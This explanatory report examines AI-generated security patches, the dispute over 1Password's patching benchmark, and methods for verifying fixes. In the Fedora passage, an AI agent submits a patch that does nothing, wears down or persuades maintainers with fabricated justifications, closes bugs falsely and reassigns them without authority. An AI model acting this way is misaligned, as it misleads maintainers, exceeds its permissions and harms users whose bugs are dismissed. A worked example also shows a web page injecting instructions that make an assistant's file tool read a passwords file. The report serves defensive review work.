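The flaw in Spring AI shows how a patch can count as a complete fix and still be fragile. The library passes some user text to an expression evaluator, a component that reads a short formula and computes its result. The evaluator that Spring AI used could look up values, but it could also run commands on the server.

An attacker can exploit this by sending text that the evaluator treats as part of the formula. Suppose the program takes a name and puts it between quotation marks. The attacker sends a name that contains a quotation mark, followed by a command. The evaluator treats that quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the command.

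Both AI models often responded by "escaping" certain characters, which means marking them so that the evaluator treats them as ordinary text. In outline, with the correct repair underneath:

```
text = escape_some_characters(user_text)     # typical AI patch
evaluate(text, allowed = everything)

evaluate(user_text, allowed = safe_lookups)  # correct fix
```

After the AI patch, the quotation mark no longer ends the name, and the proof of concept fails. But the evaluator can still run commands. Like any denylist, the patch blocks only the inputs it was written to block, and any other part of the program that sends user text to the same evaluator would stay open to attack. The correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that cannot run commands, even if an attacker finds a new way to insert them.

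### Good and bad advice

A programmer who asks an AI for a patch often includes a theory about the cause, and the theory may be wrong. 1Password found that the share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt contained only vetted, correct information, and fell to 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix. *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026) reports that, in the revised paper, models given no advice about the fix wrote clean patches 24.7% of the time, compared with 7.4% for models given a plausible but wrong suggestion. In some runs, a model followed the bad suggestion even after finding evidence against it in the code.

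The effect was much larger in the August version of the paper, with success rates of 65.0% for correct guidance and 15.2% for wrong guidance. The later figure of 31% may come from a different set of prompts or a narrower definition of success. In both versions, wrong guidance does real harm, but the benefit of correct guidance is much less certain.

### The dispute over the figures

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a reply called "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, summarizes the reply's main objections, which are that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, others forbade them to run tests, and the models used default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones.

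These objections weaken the 26% average considerably. An average over good and bad prompts depends on how many of each the researchers included, and a team that lets its agent run tests and gives it accurate information has no reason to expect the same rate. It was still worth testing how models respond to bad advice, since bug reports do contain it. But bad advice cannot explain most of the failures, because 1Password itself counted only 31% of patches as clean when the advice was correct. The ban on testing and the default settings might explain more.

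Trail of Bits also calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit that the researchers had supplied. It left out cases in which the agent seemed to have used the official fix. The total is about half the number that 1Password analyzed, so the 86% and the 26% describe different sets of patches, and they also measure different things. The 86% shows that most of the patches had some effect, but it doesn't measure whether they blocked other ways of attacking the same flaw or preserved the program's behavior. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself warned that 86% is far too generous as a repair rate. The PatchBench results show that many repairs can be bad even when a high share of patches block the exploit.

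Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a project that uses AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests from the project's first week. Mierczuk and colleagues criticized two of the project's patches in their paper, which was also the first publication of a new research team at 1Password.

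The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer was much angrier, accusing the company in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) of publishing figures that its authors knew to be wrong. The errors are real, but the accusation goes further than the evidence, since the authors described the errors in their own paper. When they reviewed patches themselves, the automatic grade matched theirs only 65.9% of the time. Some mismatches may have been between neighboring categories, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the averages.

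The two largest grading errors traced both made the patches look safer than they were. The graders were told to treat the official fix as correct, but the first official fix for "Copy Fail", the Linux flaw, contained a counting mistake that the maintainers corrected in their next change. The models reproduced that mistake in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders noticed it in only 24. If the other 224 counted as new vulnerabilities, the overall share of patches that added a vulnerability would rise from 4.5% to about 8%. In Chrome, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw to another function instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

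Both errors made the models look better than they were. Ottenheimer's evidence therefore suggests that fewer than 26% of these patches were clean. This is compatible with Trail of Bits' objections, which suggest that the same models would do better under normal working conditions.

Ottenheimer also objects that the study has no human baseline. This does not change how many AI patches failed, but without a baseline the study cannot show whether human programmers would have done better than 26% on the same six flaws in the same conditions. The post offers two human fixes that can be checked, the first Linux patch and a fix for the web server freenginx. Both were defective, but two cases are too few to give a rate.

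Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticizes the scholarship of the FLAWED paper. The paper claims that there is very little earlier work on the subject and cites only 19 sources, most of them company blog posts. It omits, for example, Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI repair of crashes found by fuzzers, which cites earlier work at Google. Hussain also found arithmetic mistakes and a diagram without the asterisks that its caption mentions. The paper describes comments from three people in the industry as "peer review", which normally means independent assessment for a journal or conference. These faults don't show that the patch counts are wrong, but they are reasons to check the counts before relying on them. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, called for a correction or a retraction.

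### What 1Password changed

1Password revised the paper and its blog post on October 26, 2026. The new title refers to "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities", in answer to a complaint, shared by Wheeler, that news reports often left out how difficult the six flaws were. The company now explains at the start of the post that the average includes prompts of mixed accuracy. It also concedes that the limits on the agents may have held them back, and suggests studying stronger verification next. It has released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, so that others can regrade them.

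The main percentages are the same in the August paper and the revised post, but the stated hypothesis almost reversed. In the August paper, the hypothesis was that the models would fail, or add new flaws, more than 30% of the time. In the revised post, it was that they would succeed more than 67% of the time. Hoodlet co-wrote the August paper but not the revisions.

In a comment included in the post, Anthropic advised that checks on patches should run the code instead of only reading it, and that experts should remain the final reviewers for now. An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including automatic validation. At a 26% success rate, each clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11, but someone still has to identify the clean ones. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that a reviewer who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one.

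### Why the rates differ

Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in both the 1Password study and PatchBench, where it passed every check on 56.8% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code. The choice of model therefore cannot explain most of the difference between the two studies. The prompts are a more likely cause. PatchBench gave every agent a working proof of concept, a crash report and the commands for building the program, and it gave no false advice.

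The choice of flaws also matters. *CVE-Bench* uses 20 recent flaws in Python projects and excludes any whose fix needed a major redesign, so most of the repairs are small and self-contained. 1Password deliberately did the reverse. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and reported repair scores of 90% for Codex and 87.5% for Claude Code. These agents were older than those in PatchBench, so their higher scores must come from easier tasks, easier checks or fixes that the models already knew.

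Careful human reviewers find mistakes that automatic checks miss. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the DARPA competition, for a total of 630 attempts. The team reviewed the patches by hand and sorted 145 wrong ones by type, so at least 23% of the attempts failed. Of the wrong patches, 55 changed what the program did and 38 treated only the symptom. An earlier study of systems from the same competition, cited by Shen and colleagues, found that between 16% and 38% of the patches were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check.

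Maintainers may reject a patch for reasons that no test covers. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The study covered general programming tasks, not security. Its agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would.

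Two studies can also report very different percentages for the same result. Suppose an AI writes 100 patches, 40 pass the project's tests, and 10 of those 40 are still open to attack. The failure rate is 10% of all the patches but 25% of the ones that passed, and a maintainer who only looks at patches with passing tests faces the higher rate. In *Why LLMs Fail*, another analysis of AI-written patches, 33 patches, or 10.3%, passed the functional tests but stayed exploitable. That figure can't be compared directly with Northwestern's one in three, which covers only patches that had already stopped the crash and includes patches that broke something else.

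### Newer models

CyberScoop pointed out that 1Password had not tested newer models such as Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PatchBench did include GPT-5.6 Sol, and its results allow a comparison between older and newer models running in the same agent, OpenHands:

| Older model → newer model | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check | Stopped the crash but failed another check |
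|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% → 98.1% | 42.3% → 58.2% | 56% → 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% → 93.0% | 38.0% → 47.9% | 56% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.7% → 77.9% | 31.5% → 44.1% | 45% → 43% |

The last column is a share of the patches that stopped the original crash, calculated from the other two columns. It fell in every row, so a patch that stops the attack is now more likely to be a real fix. OpenAI's models improved the most, but testing only the original crash would hardly have shown this because GPT-5 already passed that test 96% of the time. The Claude comparison is less direct because Opus models are larger and more expensive than Sonnet models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so these rates may overstate how often the best systems now fail.

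Newer benchmarks also give agents less help. *EviRepair* (2026) tests recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.2. In one part of the test, agents must repair 230 flaws from written descriptions, with no proof of concept to rerun and no internet access. In *CWE-bench* (2026), the agent must find the flaw itself, then write a patch that blocks the attack and preserves normal behavior. Its developers have published 100 tasks and are keeping another 150 private so that future models cannot learn the answers in training.

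### People without AI

None of the main benchmarks measures how often human programmers would fail on the same tasks. A pilot study at the University of Trento compared people working with and without AI assistance, and all of the fake fixes came from people working without it. The pilot is too small to show that AI makes fake fixes rarer, but its result is a reason not to blame them on AI alone.

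## What happens when unproved fixes reach open-source projects?

Some unproved fixes get merged. In May 2026 the developers of Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora Linux, released a change from an AI agent that did nothing about the bug it was supposed to fix. They removed it within days, and nobody has reported any damage. More often, maintainers lose time because they have to check each report and patch, including the many that their senders never checked.

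### A fix for the wrong problem

The Anaconda case began when the Fedora installer stopped with the message "Cannot allocate memory" while trying to add Fedora to the list of systems that a laptop can start. A reply to the bug report suggested running the installer with the option `split_lock_detect=off`, which changes how Linux responds to an unusual kind of memory access that can slow down the whole computer. On May 21, harryfrecker (2026) reported in *Installation of the system failed* that they had tried the option, but installation still failed with a different error message.

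An AI agent using the GitHub account "nathan9513-aps" sent Anaconda a pull request that it described as a fix for the installation failure. The patch added `split_lock_detect` to a list of options in a settings file. When a user starts the installer with one of these options, Anaconda copies it to the new system, so that it also applies after installation. In outline:

```
preserved_arguments = [..., split_lock_detect]   # added by the patch

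for option in options_given_to_installer:
    if option in preserved_arguments:
        copy option to the installed system
```

The patch could not have helped at the step that failed, because it did not turn the option on, and a failed installation leaves no working system to copy the option to. The agent also wrote that the change would avoid a crash. Eric Sandeen wrote on the Fedora mailing list that, from a quick look at the Linux code, the default response to a split lock is only a warning. Sandeen could not tell where the idea of a crash had come from and supposed the AI had made it up.

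The laptop's owner eventually installed Fedora by deleting the machine's Secure Boot keys, which apparently allowed the installer to change the startup list. The owner still suspected that the option had some effect, since turning it off had consistently changed the error message. Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, offered a likelier explanation. If the startup list already has an entry called "Fedora", Anaconda fails when it tries to delete that entry; otherwise it fails when it tries to create one. The owner did not repeat the successful installation without the option, which would have shown whether the option mattered.

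The patch was for an ordinary bug, not a security flaw, but as with a security fix, the maintainers had to decide whether a confident explanation matched what the code did.

### How the patch got in

The maintainers questioned the fix. Williamson wrote that the agent answered objections with "LLM-generated justifications that eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Martin Kolman, identified as an Anaconda maintainer in Borisov's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*, gave a slightly different account on the Fedora mailing list. He said the team had spent a lot of time reviewing pull requests from what looked like an eager newcomer. The replies began to seem odd after a while but remained plausible, and the newcomer neither argued nor ignored questions.

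Williamson's version suggests that the agent wore the maintainer down, and Kolman's that it persuaded them. Both can be true. Either way, the agent had an advantage over human contributors because it could write another explanation in seconds, while the maintainer had to compare each one with the code.

Better evidence was available five days before the patch reached a release, when the laptop owner reported in Fedora's bug tracker that the option had not made installation work. A maintainer who had asked for one successful installation on an affected machine, instead of another explanation, would probably have found that report.

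Anaconda 45.5 came out on May 26 and included the patch, according to AI Beat (2026) and Tutorial of Life (2026). Kolman later found that the release contained two of the agent's pull requests. On the day it came out, another developer closed the owner's second report as a duplicate of the first.

### How Fedora noticed

Suspicious changes in the bug tracker, not the patch itself, exposed the agent. AI Beat credits Yanko Kaneti with noticing them and raising them in a project chat channel. Williamson then went through the account's history. On May 27 he wrote to its owner, Nathan Giovannini, and copied in Fedora's developers and testers.

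Williamson's message listed several problems besides the Anaconda patch. The agent had assigned dozens of bugs to Giovannini, who had no authority to fix them in Fedora. It had closed bugs as soon as it proposed a fix to the project that wrote the affected software, before Fedora's users could receive it. It had dismissed other reports with comments that sometimes just repeated the report. In one case, it confidently blamed the computer's firmware and recommended installing a driver, advice that Williamson considered difficult and potentially harmful.

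These false closures may have been worse for users than the patch. Maintainers have reason to stop looking into a bug once it is closed, so a person whose computer still doesn't work has to notice the mistake and ask them to reopen it.

By May 28 the Anaconda team had removed the patch. Kolman suggested withdrawing the 45.5 build from Fedora as a precaution, and version 45.6 came out without the patch on June 2. The Linux news site LWN reported in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) that the agent had sent pull requests to several other projects, some of which accepted them. The projects included the image viewer Gwenview, a tool that openSUSE developers use to build packages, and a component that handles administrator permissions on the LXQt desktop. Williamson posted warnings on the pull requests he could trace, but GitHub had disabled one of the accounts, which made a complete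 list hard to assemble.

### Who ran the agent?

Giovannini told Williamson privately that someone had stolen his credentials and that he had not run the agent. A message under his name then repeated this on the mailing list, adding that he had regained control of his accounts and would mark anything he had personally checked with the word "NATCIOS". It also named his "official" GitHub account.

Williamson replied that the GitHub account was an hour old and that the recent emails did not read like Giovannini's earlier ones. He thought that Giovannini might be telling the truth, that Giovannini might have run the agent all along, or that an attacker might still control his email and be writing the denials. Williamson did not feel qualified to say which was true. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports the theft of the account as a fact, but nobody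 in the discussion established it.

The duration of the suspicious activity is less certain than some reports suggest. AI Beat describes about seven weeks of activity, counting from April 7, when the account changed the priority of one bug for no obvious reason. Williamson found regular suspicious activity only from May 12, about two weeks before he wrote to Giovannini.

The motive is also unknown. Kolman compared the case with the attack on xz, a widely used compression tool, in which a contributor spent about two years making useful changes and earning trust before adding a backdoor. He said only that the early stage of such an attack could look very similar, not that the Fedora agent was carrying one out. AI Beat goes further and calls the agent's choice of targets reconnaissance, since an installer and a permissions tool would both be useful to an attacker. But the agent also sent patches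 to an image viewer and an audio program, and Williamson found nothing "outright malicious" in what he reviewed. A badly supervised agent fixing whatever bugs it found would have left much the same record.

The case revived Fedora's debate about requiring two-factor authentication. Daniel Berrangé, who supports the requirement, pointed out that the project had discussed it after the xz attack but produced only a weak recommendation. Fabio Valentini replied that the agent had acted through the bug tracker and GitHub, which have logins separate from Fedora's own. Stronger logins are worth having because someone who stole a packager's account could send malware to users almost directly, but they would not stop a person from submitting a bad patch under a new account.

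### From false reports to duplicates

Most projects receive unproved work as vulnerability reports, with or without a patch. Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and is built into a vast number of devices, is an example of how quickly the problem has changed.

Curl used to pay for reports of real vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped the payments at the end of January 2026, after a stream of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. In 2025, fewer than one in twenty reports described a real vulnerability. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to GitHub, but regretted the move and returned in March, still without offering money.

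By that spring, Stenberg and several other maintainers were saying that most of the AI-assisted reports they received were credible. The end of curl's bounty may have discouraged some people who were submitting guesses for money, but it cannot explain the improvement elsewhere. Linux kernel maintainers noticed a similar change at about the same time, which suggests better AI tools were the main reason.

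Maintainers' workload did not fall when the reports improved. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained about duplicate reports on the kernel's security mailing list. People using the same AI tools were finding the same bugs and reporting them separately. A duplicate of a real report can take longer to handle than a false report, because someone has to understand the duplicate and the original well enough to see that they describe the same flaw. Reporters can't easily prevent duplicates, since projects usually keep security reports private until a fix is ready.

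Duplicates also make a flaw harder to fix. If five people send patches for the same flaw, a maintainer has to work out whether any of them removes the root cause. Similarity between the patches is little evidence that they work if the same model wrote them all.

### The advisories against OpenClaw

The open-source AI agent OpenClaw had received 1,142 security advisories by the time it was about five months old, according to *State of the Claw*, a talk by its creator, Peter Steinberger. He put the rate at about 16.6 a day, which would produce that total in about ten weeks. The senders had rated 99 of the advisories critical. *Agent Security Slop*, a set of notes that draws on the talk, puts the daily rate at roughly twice the Linux kernel's and the total at about twice what curl had received in its whole history.

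According to the notes, most of these advisories were noise, and the project closed 60% as "non-issues". The conference's summary of the talk says only that 60% were closed, and adds that the project had published about 469, or 41% of the total. The closed reports could include duplicates as well as false alarms. If "closed" and "published" are separate groups, they account for almost every report. OpenClaw therefore had to deal with several hundred reports that were sound enough to publish, as well as a great many that led nowhere.

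Steinberger also objected to the severity scores. One flaw received the maximum score, although he thought hardly anyone used the configuration it affected. Another depended on exposing a secret token in a way that OpenClaw's recommended setup avoids. It is reasonable to ask whether a flaw can affect the way people run a program, but Steinberger was defending his own product, and users do ignore recommended setups. *Agent Security Slop* itself quotes Alex Krentsel, who studied OpenClaw's code, as calling it "not a particularly secure system".

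He was also unenthusiastic about the fixes that came with the reports. According to the summary, reports rarely included a useful one, and rushing out a repair could break the product. The notes more bluntly describe an attached fix as "usually a bad fix". This is one maintainer's impression, and neither page gives a count of good and bad patches. However, it is consistent with the benchmark results.

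Many of the reports appeared to come from AI agents, but Steinberger did not trust AI to sort them unaided, so people still had to read them carefully. Volunteers could not keep up, and he credited engineers paid by companies, particularly NVIDIA, with helping to review the reports and strengthen the code. Few open-source projects are famous enough to attract that kind of help.

### What checking costs

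Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, estimates that a maintainer needs two to eight hours to deal with a report. A hundred reports would take one person 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty working weeks. An AI agent can produce a hundred reports in far less time, and its operator may never read them.

By the same estimate, the sixteen reports OpenClaw received each day would have taken 33 to 133 hours to handle, enough to occupy four to seventeen people full time. The project probably spent less, since a maintainer can reject some reports at a glance, but that rate is still unmanageable for volunteers.

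An attached patch can reduce this work or add to it. Suppose a maintainer would need four hours to write a fix and needs three to check somebody else's. If the patch is good, the maintainer saves an hour. If it is bad, the three hours are gone and the maintainer still has to write the fix. In general:

```
time without a patch = W
time with a patch    = C + (1 − p) × W

W = hours to write a fix
C = hours to check the attached patch
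p = chance that the patch is good
```

The patch saves time on average only if p is greater than C divided by W. In this example, three in four patches would have to be good to break even. If checking took one hour instead of three, one in four would be enough.

The calculation favors the patch because it assumes that the maintainer always recognizes a bad one. Good evidence, such as a test that demonstrates the flaw or a clear account of the root cause, reduces the time needed for checking and makes even an imperfect patch worth sending. For complex flaws like the ones 1Password studied, checking a patch can take nearly as long as writing one, and in that case an attached patch is useful only if it is almost certain to be right.

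The Anaconda patch is an extreme case of a patch that takes more time than it saves. It changed one line, which took almost no time to read. The maintainers spent their time on the agent's explanations, and Williamson and others then spent more time reviewing everything else the accounts had touched.

### Checking before submitting

Some organizations now check findings themselves before they contact a project. GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot with MDASH, a Microsoft system that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, and reduced thousands of findings to 99 reports.

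By Robinson's estimate, those 99 reports would take maintainers roughly 200 to 800 hours. Two thousand unfiltered findings, the fewest that "thousands" could mean, would take 4,000 to 16,000 hours. Somebody still had to merge duplicates and discard mistakes, but the pilot moved much of the work from volunteers to two companies that chose to run the search and could afford to pay for it. The reduction shows how much the companies held back. Judging the quality of what they sent would also require knowing how many of the 99 flaws the maintainers confirmed.

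Patch the Planet, a project by Trail of Bits and OpenAI, also checks its findings before submitting them, but it sends fixes as well. It opened 64 pull requests in its first week, far fewer than OpenClaw's 1,142 advisories, but a maintainer had to decide whether to accept each code change. Some were still open to dispute despite the checks, as 1Password's criticism showed.

A named team that sends a bad patch can take responsibility for it, correct it and check its other patches for the same mistake. Fedora's developers had no such team to ask, so they had to trace the agent's work themselves, without knowing whether the person answering their emails was the account's owner.

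## How do reviewers tell a real fix from a cosmetic one?

Reviewers tell a real fix from a cosmetic one by attacking the patched program as well as reading the patch. They confirm that the flaw existed, that the patch itself fixed it, that other attacks on the same defect also fail, and that ordinary users can still do their work. Reviewers who only read the code miss many flaws, and AI reviewers approve a large share of wrong patches even when they can run tests.

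### Two patches for one flaw

The AI assistant described earlier has a file tool that should read only the "project" folder, but it opens "../passwords.txt" when a web page tells it to. Suppose two contributors send patches. One rejects a suspicious string, and the other works out where the path leads:

```
read_file(name):                          # string check
    if "../" in name: return ERROR
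    return open(folder + "/" + name)

read_file(name):                          # path check
    path = resolve(folder + "/" + name)   # follows dots and shortcuts
    if not path.starts_with(resolve(folder) + "/"): return ERROR
    return open(path)
```

Each comes with a test that requests "../passwords.txt", and each passes it.

The reviewer starts by writing down the harm and who could cause it. This is put as a rule that must always hold, which programmers call an invariant. Here, the invariant might be that nobody who controls what the assistant reads can make it open a file outside the project folder. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recommends documenting the invariants whenever AI-written code affects permissions, identity or payments. It also recommends at least one negative test, which tries something the software should refuse.

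Writing this down determines what will later count as a failure, though it doesn't show whether either patch works. If attackers can supply only file names, a shortcut inside the folder is dangerous only if somebody on the team put it there. If the assistant also works on code downloaded from strangers, the download may contain a shortcut. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*, a guide to its Codex Security tool, tells users to state the attacker's input and the expected invariant. If the invariant is unclear, the tool should ask for it instead of guessing.

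### Before, after and without the patch

The reviewer next runs the proof of concept on the unpatched program. A good test is to put a file containing a made-up phrase outside the folder and see whether the tool returns the phrase. If the reviewer forgets to create the file, the tool will report an error both before and after the patch, and the patch will get credit for the error. *P2Patch* therefore sorts attempts into "reproduced", "blocked" and "inconclusive", which includes timeouts and failed builds. If the system cannot reproduce a reported flaw, it reports a failure instead of writing a patch.

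Reproducing a flaw shows that it is real in the version and configuration tested, but failing to reproduce it does not rule it out, since the attack may need a different configuration. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, warns people who report flaws in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that maintainers will give low priority to reports without a proof of concept.

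The reviewer then applies each patch and tries the request again. Both patches now block it. When a flaw depends on timing, an attack can fail by chance, so in the Northwestern study discussed earlier, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) ran each proof of concept ten times and required every run to finish without the crash.

Next, the reviewer removes the patch but keeps its test, which should now fail. If it still passes, the test is useless, perhaps because it looks for the file in the wrong place. Removing the patch also rules out other reasons the attack stopped working, such as a library update installed at the same time. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes an AI system that had to show, for each of 23 findings, that the attack worked, failed with the patch, and worked again without it. All 23 patches passed, but the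 researchers caution that this does not measure general correctness. They also relied on the AI's own transcript of the results and did not rerun the attacks. A reviewer should rerun them.

These three runs would have exposed the Anaconda patch in Fedora, which had no effect on the failure it was meant to fix. The runs cannot distinguish the string check from the path check, because both stop the demonstrated attack. A patch can also stop a demonstration by coincidence. *PoCo* (2025), a study of exploits for blockchain programs, points out that a proof of concept may reach only a step on the way to the defect, and a patch that removes this step will block the proof of concept. Looking for the made-up phrase helps here, because the tool can return it only if the attack has worked.

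### Attacks the author did not see

The reviewer now tries requests that the patches' authors did not test. Each one must first work on the unpatched program. A request for "/home/ana/passwords.txt" fails even without a patch, because the tool looks for that path inside the project folder, so neither patch deserves credit for blocking it. These requests do work:

| Request | No patch | String check | Path check |
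|---|---|---|---|
| `../passwords.txt` | Opens the secret | Refuses | Refuses |
| `..\passwords.txt` on Windows | Opens the secret | Opens the secret | Refuses |
| `link/passwords.txt`, where "link" is a shortcut out of the folder | Opens the secret | Opens the secret | Refuses |
| `../project-old/keys.txt` | Opens the secret | Refuses | Refuses |

The second and third requests show that the string check is cosmetic. The fourth tests for an easy mistake in the path check. If the programmer had left out the final slash, "/work/project-old/keys.txt" would pass, because it begins with "/work/project".

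The developers of plexus-utils, a library used by many Java projects, made this mistake in 2016 when they tried to fix a flaw that let files in an archive escape from the folder where the program unpacked them. Their check only compared the folder paths as text. According to *P2Patch*, files could still escape into a neighboring folder whose longer name began with the same letters, until the developers added the path separator to the check in 2025. The 2016 patch was based on the right idea about the flaw and changed the right part of the code, so a reviewer could easily have approved it after reading it.

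P2Patch attacks its own patches, and every attack that succeeds becomes a permanent test for later versions. The researchers then tried the finished patches against attacks that P2Patch had not used in writing them. The patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fixes stop, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass.

Hidden tests need checking too, since a faulty one can reject a good patch. The University of Trento pilot study in *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) used hidden "ghost tests" to catch fake fixes. The researchers kept a scenario only if a known correct patch passed the scenario's ghost tests and the unpatched code failed them.

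When a search finds no bypass, the reviewer knows only that this search failed. The result is stronger evidence of a real fix if the people searching were skilled, knew how the patch worked and had plenty of time.

### Other routes to the same defect

An attacker needs only one route to the defect, but a correct patch has to close them all, as *PoCo* observes. The reviewer therefore searches the assistant's code for every place that opens a file, and might find a second tool:

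```
search_files(subfolder, text):
    for file in list(folder + "/" + subfolder):
        if text in open(file): report file
```

Both contributors changed only `read_file`, so a search of the subfolder ".." still covers files outside the project. Even the path check is fragile until its author moves it into one function that both tools must use to open files.

Reading the code can also reveal flaws that tests rarely trigger. The path check examines a path and then opens it. Between the two steps, someone who can change files in the folder might replace an ordinary file with a shortcut. Whether this matters depends on which attackers the reviewer listed at the start.

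*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes how experts reconstruct the cause of a crash from the crash report and the behavior of the proof of concept, then judge whether the patch removes that cause or only guards the place where the program crashed. Their judgment is usually reliable, but the work is too slow for the number of flaws now waiting for repair.

### Legitimate use

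Finally, reviewers check that the software still does what people need. A request for "src/../README.md" goes into a subfolder and comes back out without leaving the project. The string check refuses it, while the path check allows it. In the PHP case described earlier, a test of `range(9.9, '0')`, a legitimate call that mixes a number with text, exposed the overcautious patch.

If no such tests exist, the reviewer can use differential testing, which means running two versions of the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. This finds many differences that are hard to judge. Wu and colleagues discuss an audit of 877 AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Comparing the patches with the official fixes flagged 260, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught. Researchers examined 77 of the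 flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Sometimes nobody had specified how the program should handle an input, and sometimes the official fix had changed something by accident.

The path check has the same problem. If the team deliberately put a shortcut to shared documents in the project folder, the patch blocks it. Only the project's owners can say whether the patch has broken something or is working as intended.

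### What a passed check is worth

The chance that a patch is sound once it has passed a check depends partly on the check and partly on the quality of the patches coming in:

```
chance that a passing patch is sound = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

p = share of all patches that are sound
s = share of sound patches that pass the check
f = share of unsound patches that pass the check
```

The share of passing patches that are sound depends on how many unsound patches also pass. Suppose 40 of 100 patches are sound and all 40 pass. If half of the 60 unsound patches also pass, 70 patches pass in total and 57% of them are sound. If only a tenth of the unsound patches pass, the total is 46 and 87% of them are sound.

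Figures Meta published in 2025 fit this formula. An older model, Llama 4 Maverick, had written 44 patches that survived ten minutes of fuzzing, but security experts judged only five of them correct. Differential testing against the official fixes passed all five, along with 7 of the 39 wrong ones. The test results matched the experts' judgments on 84% of the patches, yet only 42% of the patches that passed (5 of 12) were correct. If half of the patches had been correct, a test with the same error rates would have raised that share to about 85%.

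A second check helps only if it catches patches that the first one missed. In the example with 40 sound patches, two independent checks that each pass half of the unsound ones would leave 15 unsound, so 73% of those that passed both would be sound. If both checks miss the same patches, the figure stays at 57%. A reviewer therefore learns much more from trying one request through a shortcut than from rerunning "../passwords.txt" a hundred times.

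The formula doesn't measure how many good patches the check rejects. A check that accepted one good patch and rejected the other 99 patches would score 100%, so reviewers should look at s separately, especially when good patches are scarce.

### How well people find flaws by reading

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 146 people, most of them working in software, reviewed a Java program for managing employees' vacations. Eighty of them reviewed code with SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which text from a user can become part of a database command. The other 66 reviewed code that accepted a negative amount, which a user could exploit. Reviewers found the SQL injection flaw in 52 of 80 cases and the negative-amount flaw in only 14 of 66.

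The researchers then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 people found it, but 60 never did. Several who missed the negative amount had found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted, and thought it was the vulnerability. Everyone who missed the vulnerability got both the warning and a second look, so this experiment cannot show how much each helped.

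In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave four groups different instructions before a single code review. The code contained two flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
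| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to look for security flaws roughly tripled the share who noticed MD5. The paper says it made them "eight times more likely" to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists made no significant difference, even the short one, which contained only relevant items. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

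These reviewers were looking for flaws in new features, not judging repairs. Someone who reviews a pull request called "security fix" is already thinking about security, so another reminder may help less. Naming a specific attack to look for may help more, since reviewers in the 2021 experiment recognized the famous attack far more often than the obscure one.

### How well AI models judge patches

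Many projects now ask an AI model to review patches before a person does. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 AI-written patches for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the code, run commands and write their own tests, but could not see the official fix.

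At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. At low effort, it accepted 37 of the wrong patches. Whenever a model skipped its reasoning stage, it approved the patch. An Opus review cost about 12 cents at high effort and 4 cents at low effort.

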